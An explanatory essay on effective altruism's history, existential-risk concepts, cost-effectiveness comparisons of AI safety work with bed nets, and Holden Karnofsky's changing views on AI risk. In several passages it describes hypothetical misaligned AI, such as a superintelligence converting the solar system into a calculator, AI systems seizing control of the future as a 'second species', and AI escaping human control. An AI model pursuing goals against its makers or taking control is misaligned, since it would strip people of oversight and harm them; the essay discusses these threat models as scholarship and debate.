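# Effective altruism, existential risk from AI, and the argument that AI is a competing species

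## What effective altruism and existential risk are

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then do it. It began around 2009, and at first its members gave mostly to charities that fight disease and poverty in poor countries. Its founders later ranked advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the most serious threats to humanity's future, and the movement used its money and recruits to build much of the research field that works on the problem. Philosophers call a threat of this size an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. One short argument for the danger is that powerful AI would be like a new species that is more capable than ours and competes with it.

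### The drowning child and the price of helping

The central idea is older than the movement. In November 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, lacked food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that nobody could justify this response. He gave the example of walking past a pond and seeing a child drowning in it. You ought to wade in, because getting your clothes muddy hardly matters next to a child's death.

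Singer used the example to support the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gave a weaker version, which applies only when we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even the weaker version would fundamentally change ordinary life in rich countries, because it makes no exception for distance. A Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim on you as a neighbour's child ten yards away. You also have a duty to give even if millions of other people could give instead, just as idle bystanders at the pond would not excuse you from helping. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well-dressed when you could give the money away.

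That leaves open where the money should go, a question the founders of effective altruism focused on. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2013) compared two ways to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. The money could provide one guide dog in the United States, including training for the dog and its owner. Or it could pay for surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, in more than 2,000 people, at less than $20 per person cured.

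Ord admitted that few real budgets offer that exact choice, so he turned to a compendium of estimates for 108 health programmes in developing countries. Health economists compare such programmes in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years a person loses by dying early to the years lived with a disability, multiplied by a weight for its severity. Someone who dies five years early after ten years of deafness, with a weight of one third, has lost 5 + 10 × 1/3, or about 8.3. The programmes saved between 0.02 and 300 of these years per $1,000, with a median of 5, so the best saved about 15,000 times as many as the worst and 60 times as many as the median. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) gives lower ratios for the same data, around 10,000 and 50.

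Numbers this extreme ought to raise suspicion, because the programme at the top of any list of rough estimates is probably there partly through error. Ord replied that even if the best programmes were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150. That is correct, but few donors start from the worst programme. If the same tenfold error applies to the gap between the best programme and the median, the gap falls from a factor of 60 to a factor of 6, which is still a very good reason to choose carefully.

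GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2024 that $3,000 could save a life in Nigeria by paying for medicine that protects children during the malaria season. A monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 of them, so the money treats roughly 500 children for a season, and the donor will never learn which of them would have died without it.

In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk questioned MacAskill, another of the movement's founders, about a weakness in the pond comparison. A rescuer at a pond sees the child come out of the water, whereas a donor relies on a study of averages and on a large organisation in an unfamiliar country. Critics of foreign aid such as the economist William Easterly have argued that much of it failed. MacAskill agreed that a lot of past aid achieved little and that some did harm, but he saw this as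 a reason to find out which programmes work. He also pointed out that Easterly himself exempts public health from the criticism. MacAskill's reply seems strong for malaria medicine and bed nets, which researchers can test in randomised trials. It is weaker for problems on which nobody can run a trial, such as AI.

### The organisations and their founders

GiveWell came first. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations refused to share what they had learned, so in 2007 the two left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began doing the research full time.

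In Oxford, Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* puts their number at 11,207. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd followed in 2011 with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on the same principle. (The name is the length of a working life: 40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours.)

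The two Oxford groups needed a legal parent organization, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement took its name from the Centre. The Centre's *About CEA* gives its founding year as 2011, while many histories give 2012, when the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered it.

GiveWell also partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the movement's largest funder.

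Several people therefore have a claim to be founders. The ones relevant to AI are Ord, MacAskill and Karnofsky, with Singer as their forerunner.

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to improve the world. As a first approximation, "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Singer treats giving as a duty, but this definition doesn't oblige anyone to take part. In a 2015 survey, 80% of the movement's leaders wanted the definition not to demand sacrifice, and Giving What We Can had found that more people took the pledge when recruiters presented it as an opportunity. Some members still hold Singer's view. Of the 1,843 who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation,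 although anyone could fill in the form and MacAskill treats the figures as suggestive only.

The definition also doesn't specify a cause, so a member who becomes convinced that some other problem matters more than malaria has a reason, by the movement's own standards, to switch. MacAskill rejects the idea that only randomised trials count as evidence. He gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no trial can settle.

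Many members did switch, but far from all. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and has focused mostly on it since 2025. Yet 48% of the money that Giving What We Can's pledgers donated in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing, while 14% went to reducing all global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, which it described as a one-off surge.

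### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, he classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, and genocide as local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted even a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable, horrible as both would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

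In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defined the same idea more briefly. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. He distinguished three ways of losing that potential: humanity might go extinct, civilisation might collapse and never recover, or civilisation might survive intact but locked into a terrible form.

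So an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. If Bostrom's ten-year Reich covered the whole world and never ended, billions of people would go on living, but humanity's potential would be gone. The same would be true if AI systems took control of the world and kept humans alive with no further say in it.

*Homo sapiens* could disappear without a catastrophe. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects the relevant passages. In one, Bostrom imagines our descendants evolving, or altering themselves with technology, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us. Biologists would then say that our species had ended, but Bostrom sees no reason why anything of value must have been lost. Ord likewise asks readers to count as "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we create. Read literally, these passages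 leave open whether AI replacing humans would be an existential catastrophe, since that would depend on what the AI systems were like and what they did with the future.

Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves examines whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The choice matters when an event leaves a very good future possible but very unlikely, because expected value falls sharply while the potential, in one sense, remains.

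Concern for such risks often rests on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Mounk explains it by extending Singer's pond example to distance in time, an idea he traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a drowning girl's distance from you in miles does not weaken your duty to her, perhaps her distance in years does not either, even if she will live 3,000 years from now. People can also fear extinction without accepting longtermism, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive today.

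### The vocabulary of AI risk

Another term that recurs in the debate is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. A program that can only play Go is not AGI, even if it beats the world champion. A system that could do the jobs of an accountant, a chemist and a novelist as well as the people it replaced would be a good candidate.

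Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his reasoning. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design an even better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

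A misaligned AI is a system whose aims differ from what its developers or users intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The cause is not malice but a goal that left out everything else its makers cared about. An aligned AI can still do harm. Under Burden and colleagues' definition, a system can be aligned with one person or institution, so an AI that faithfully helped a dictator would be aligned with the dictator.

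### Who worries about AI

Outsiders often treat everyone who fears AI as an effective altruist. In fact the worry grew up in three groups, which overlap.

Effective altruists are one of the groups concerned about existential risk from AI, and they came to it by comparing causes. The rationalist community became interested in AI earlier. It gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, whose users try to reason more accurately and often discuss AI. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can was founded. He at first intended to build a safe superintelligence. The institute later turned to studying how to make one safe, and since 2012 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

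Some AI researchers came to worry about existential risk from AI through their own field. One of them, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio built their careers independently of effective altruism, spending decades developing the neural networks behind today's systems. In 2023, they began to warn the public that such systems might escape human control.

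The effective altruism and existential risk communities overlap. Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of the movement, and Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many effective altruists have since taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

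Their article describes how officials in the Trump administration came to attack effective altruism by name as the source of AI "doom". It also cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most people who hold this view are not effective altruists, though the movement may have helped spread it.

The comparison of AI to a competing species is not specific to one group either. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called it the "second species argument" in 2020. The argument is roughly as follows. Humans control the fate of other animals because they are more intelligent and better at working together, not because they are stronger. If people build AI systems that are more capable than humans and have their own aims, those systems would take control of the future, as humans took it from other animals.

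"Species" here means a class of agents. The AI systems in that class need not breed, carry genes or be alive. They could be a million copies of one program or a mixture of systems from rival companies.

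## The reasoning that ranks AI above other causes

Effective altruists came to rank AI above malaria through cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems to find where extra effort does the most good. No trial can measure how much good comes from working to prevent extinction, so they break the question into parts and estimate each one separately.

### Good done per extra dollar

Coefficient Giving created the usual method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with exact units. It has three factors:

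- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When you multiply them, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. The formula is true by definition, so any dispute is about the numbers that go into it.

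A low score on one factor can rule out a problem that scores high on the others. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think prevention is very hard. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it.

Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem. A dollar then goes ten times as far on a problem that receives a tenth of the money. *Against neglectedness* objects that this assumption gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection seems fair for a new research field, where early funders may find no easy opportunities.

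AI did very well on this factor. MacAskill told Mounk that philanthropists spend about $10 billion a year on climate change and perhaps a thirtieth or a hundredth of that on AI, which would be $100 million to $330 million.

80,000 Hours' scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but the organization doesn't take them literally. It thinks the true gaps are smaller, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

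### Bed nets and AI, counting people alive now

The forecaster Eli Lifland tried the comparison in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He gave no weight to future generations, to see whether AI would still come out ahead. These were his inputs:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8 billion | Population data |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | 10% | Guess, from Ord |
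| Extra spending | $100 million a year for 30 years | The 30 years are a guess |
| Share of the AI risk that this spending removes | 1% | Guess, from an old 80,000 Hours estimate |
| Cost of saving a life with bed nets | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate, which draws on trials |

To fit the AI figures into the three factors, suppose that the world already spends $100 million a year on the problem, or $3 billion over 30 years. A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, so solving 1% of the problem saves 8 million. An extra $3 billion doubles the spending, and the doubling solves 1% of the problem. So:

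(8 million lives ÷ 1% solved) × (1% solved ÷ 100% increase) × (100% increase ÷ $3 billion) = 8 million lives ÷ $3 billion

That is $375 per life, a twelfth of the cost with bed nets.

Lifland called the two roughly equal despite the twelvefold difference, because he thought estimates like these could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. Several corrections also raise the AI figure. If spending has since grown tenfold and a doubling still solves only 1% of the problem, the cost rises to $3,750. Many people alive now will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, although this matters less if the danger comes within a decade or two. And bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

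*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) put the average age of people alive at 38 and their life expectancy at 70.5, which leaves them 32.5 years each, while a child saved from malaria might live another 60. Lewis also assumed that the total risk of extinction this century was only 1%, and his model gave an average cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved. Bed nets, at $4,500 per child saved, cost about $75 per year of life. Two careful estimates that counted only people now alive therefore disagreed about whether reducing extinction risk is more cost-effective than bed nets, largely because they started from different guesses. MacAskill told Mounk that such work "may rival bed nets," and this evidence can't support a much stronger claim.

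Spending to prevent catastrophes is easier to justify for governments than for donors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is the same every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The US government is normally willing to spend millions of dollars to save one life, so many prevention projects would pass its usual cost-benefit test. A project that saves a life for $1 million would pass, even though a donor could save more lives by spending the same money on bed nets.

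Counting only people alive now can also justify building superintelligence despite a high risk of extinction, which most effective altruists would dislike. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine invented by a superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

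Bostrom's fuller models leave time for safety research, and they mostly favour waiting a few years at most. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, still reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. The model weakens the case for a very long pause, but not the case for safety research. With 1,400 years of life at stake, cutting the risk by one percentage point gives each person 14 more years in expectation, compared with 0.4 if only 40 years are at stake.

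### Counting future generations

The number of lives at stake becomes far larger once future people count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put reducing existential risk before everything else.

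Bostrom also calculated what sudden extinction would mean for people already alive. About six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each, a loss he placed "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counted only those people should therefore see existential risk as very important but not as dominating every other concern, unless some of them might live long enough to share in the settlement of space. In the paper that launched the argument, the case for ranking extinction far above malaria thus rests mostly on future generations.

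Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the argument to a wide audience. MacAskill argues that future people matter, that there could be a huge number of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. Ord adds reasons that don't depend on how long the future is. For example, we might owe it to past generations not to throw away what they built, and humanity might be the only intelligent life in the universe.

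The argument based on future generations requires more assumptions than the one based on people alive now. You have to believe that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. Many people reject this, and think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. You also have to expect that the future will be good on balance, and that surviving the next century or so would probably lead to a very long future. If you accept all this, work on AI can do a hundredth as much good for people alive today as bed nets do and still do more good overall.

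Shulman and Thornley object that a government that took this argument literally would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

### Thorstad's result

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the expectation of a long future. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it now does surprisingly little good.

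Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century becomes 1 − (1 − f)r. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v plus the expected value of everything later, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. So the new expected value is [1 − (1 − f)r] × v/r, and the gain is

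[1 − (1 − f)r] × v/r − (1 − r) × v/r = fr × v/r = fv

With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%, and the expected value of the future rises by 0.1v, from 4v to 4.1v.

The gain does not depend on the risk r. When r is high, a 10% cut removes more risk, but the future it protects is shorter because some later catastrophe will probably end it, and these two effects cancel exactly. If r were 0.2% instead of 20%, the cut would remove a hundredth as much risk, but the future would be worth a hundred times as much, so the gain would still be 0.1v.

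A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still enormous, and it could justify the cost of many projects to prevent a catastrophe. But it is roughly the same size as the benefit to people alive now, not astronomically larger, so counting future generations no longer makes existential risk far more important than other causes.

More optimistic assumptions raise the gain less than you might expect. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much and so on, the gain rises to 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5v. In the original model, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gains only 5/9 of v. Economists also have doubts about growth, because birth rates fall as countries get richer. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) answer the question in their title, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation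 Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, with "not in standard population models".

What can rescue the argument is a fall in later risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has become powerful before becoming wise. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s, and the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

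fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

Take r = 0.2 and f = 0.1 again, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century. The part before the plus sign comes to 0.036v. The part after it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or almost 16v. So the gain is about 160 times as large as before, and it keeps growing as the later risk approaches zero:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
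|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

This reasoning requires the danger to end soon and almost completely. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is so unlikely to survive it that the risk remaining afterward hardly matters.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end this way. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but says little about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry Ord come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. A superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably also overpower a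 few colonists on Mars.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself ends the time of perils. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended might be able to prevent engineered pandemics, wars and the launch of other dangerous AI systems. If so, there might be only one or two dangerous centuries and very little risk afterwards. Of the routes to safety, this one best fits the views of people who rank AI first, but it depends on two speculative forecasts, one of how dangerous AI is and one of how safe the world would be once AI went well.

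### Tiny probabilities

The time of perils matters even if you aren't confident in it. If it has a 1% chance of being true, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, that chance alone adds 1.6v to the expected gain, 16 times the whole gain under constant risk. Matthew Rendall makes a similar reply to Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), arguing that we know so little about future risk that it would be overconfident to rule out humanity surviving for a billion years.

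The same reasoning works with a chance of one in a million, or one in a trillion, as long as the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, the mugger can promise a sum big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, and that something must be wrong with a rule that implies he shouldn't.

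Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the harms of automated systems. They argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by endless future generations, the result outweighs anything that affects only the present, including human rights violations. They add that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements, which it is a mistake to treat like the measured odds of a coin toss.

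The usual reply is that the estimates aren't tiny. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, and the median answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was 5%. Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with the wording of the question, but they point out that a risk above some low threshold is often enough to justify action. Even a 1% risk is too high to count as a case of Pascal's mugging. Wearing a seat belt isn't considered one, and the risk of dying in a car accident over a decade is closer to 0.1%.

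That reply works for the chance of a catastrophe, but a donor should care about the chance of preventing one, which is much smaller. In Lifland's example, $3 billion lowers the risk by one part in a thousand, so a $3,000 donation lowers it by one part in a billion. The expected benefit is eight lives saved, but the donation almost certainly changes nothing. A single vote in a national election is also very unlikely to change the outcome, yet voting can still be reasonable because votes add up. Donations to AI safety add up too, but even the full $3 billion would have a 99.9% chance of not affecting whether the catastrophe happens.

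For people who count only the living, work on AI risk is an ordinary bet with a low chance of success. At most 8 billion lives are at stake, and that number can't be raised to make up for weak evidence. Pascal's mugging, in which a huge possible payoff justifies acting on a tiny probability, is a serious problem only for those who would still fund the work if the odds were a million times worse, because the future might contain 10^23 people.

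### Whether anyone can tell what helps

All these calculations assume that the money reduces the risk, but it might do nothing or make things worse. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection, which sounds like a pure safety technology. Ord and others think researching it would be a bad idea, because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had ever answered Thorstad properly. The economist Philip Trammell pointed to Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism, which uses the example of detecting dangerous asteroids rather than deflecting them. Astronomers can predict orbits precisely, so there is little doubt about whether the work helps. Karthik Tadepalli replied that longtermists mostly fund things other than asteroid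 monitoring. An argument that works for asteroids does little to support people who spend their money on AI. Trammell answered that he was not defending AI work or longtermism itself, only claiming that Greaves and MacAskill had rebutted one of Thorstad's papers before Thorstad wrote it.

Even people who agree about the danger from AI disagree about the remedies. Some think research on making AI systems safer also makes them more useful, and so speeds up the race to build them. In the comments on his own post, Lifland wrote that it was unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

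Suppose, in his example, that the $3 billion has a 60% chance of cutting the AI risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.2%, and the cost per life saved rises from $375 to $1,875, still less than for bed nets. If the chances are 52% and 48%, the cost is $9,375, about twice as much as for bed nets. Someone who counts future generations could accept either figure, as long as the money is more likely to help than to harm. For someone who counts only people alive now, the choice between AI and malaria depends on whether the chance of helping is 60% or 52%, and nobody can yet tell which for most work on AI safety.

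## How the founders changed their minds about AI

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute were both founded before GiveWell and Giving What We Can, so the dates only partly fit the common description of effective altruism as an anti-poverty movement that later switched to AI.

Ord knew these ideas before he launched Giving What We Can in 2009. In 2006, he and Bostrom published a paper about bias in debates over enhancing human intelligence. In 2008, Ord and two colleagues wrote about how to judge the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They pointed out that when physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is probably much larger. Ord was already thinking about threats to the whole world, though neither paper was about AI and most of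 his work was then on global poverty.

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. So the idea was there from the start, and the founders came to take it more seriously.

### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of his reasons. He met Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told him about unusual ways to do good and pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that he found the topic fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI wouldn't necessarily share human values. But hardly any experts endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that he didn't know about. When he tried arguments like the Institute's on his friends, they generally thought the arguments seemed "crazy in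 a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

By 2010, GiveWell's readers were asking whether they should donate to the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a good place to donate. In the comments, he explained that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the number. But he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, so he thought donating would be like handing Pascal's mugger the wallet.

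In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case. The institute thought that someone might build AGI within 20 to 100 years, and that it would pursue some goal and be too powerful for anyone to stop. The AGI would probably wipe out humanity unless its makers took great care to give it a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built AGI.

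Karnofsky's first objection was that this plan was extremely dangerous. Suppose the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked it. Karnofsky thought there would still be a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would end in disaster. Cryptographers have spent decades proving that their systems are secure, and still sometimes discover that a proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. They can fix the system and try again, but the makers of an all-powerful AI could not.

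Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool that scores each possible route and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that almost all software could run as a tool, and that AGI probably could too. He thought a tool AGI would be much safer, and that people could use it to help design a safe agent. He argued that the institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging work on agents.

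Some of the institute's supporters replied that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone that reckless was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought it would make more sense to work on security measures to stop them.

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the criticism and answered his point about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. One weakness of the comparison with Google Maps is that a driver can see that a route ends in the right city, but nobody could check a superintelligence's plan for reorganising an economy that easily. People who carried out the plan would be trusting the AI almost as much as if it had acted by itself.

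The third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many things going a particular way. Computers already beat humans at some tasks and were steadily getting better at others, so there might be no sudden jump to AGI. By the time AGI arrived, more limited AI systems might have changed the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

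Karnofsky mentioned other doubts, including whether a hostile AI would attack humans at all. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and don't value their welfare, but haven't eradicated them and might prefer to make a deal if mosquitoes could negotiate. But he said that if he had only had doubts like these, he would have thought the institute's case strong enough to invest in.

He also had a low opinion of the institute as an organisation. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

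Karnofsky advised donors not to give money to the institute. He still called reducing the risk of global catastrophes "a relatively high-potential cause", and suggested that people who cared about it put money aside for better organisations.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against the institute, but weren't interested in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious.

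Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky read the critics and found them unconvincing. He noticed that no AI researcher was using the argument he had made about tools and agents. He had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but after reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that they did not.

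Karnofsky also had technical reasons for changing his mind. Researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. This seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Researchers were also excited about deep learning, which produces systems whose reasoning is very hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had imagined a tool that showed its user how it had reached its answer. He still thought tools might work, but he was less confident.

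If AGI is likely to be an agent, Karnofsky's first objection becomes an argument for worrying about AI. He had claimed that even an agent designed with enormous care would probably cause a disaster. An agent built in a hurry by competing companies would presumably be worse.

By 2016, Karnofsky had stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, and he put much less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. He kept several of his other views, including his rejection of arguments that relied on tiny probabilities. But he had learned that the leading people at the two institutes rarely used such arguments, and usually tried to show that a danger had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

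Karnofsky also still valued feedback loops, in which you try something, see how it goes and adjust. But he no longer thought they were essential, partly because he had studied the history of philanthropy and found more successful long-term projects than he expected. He was also impressed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple reasoning to reach conclusions that most of his contemporaries rejected, such as that women should have equal rights and that homosexuality should be legal. Karnofsky continued to defend people who gave to GiveWell's charities, and rejected the claim that such giving was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations.

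Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was only fairly confident in this estimate, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

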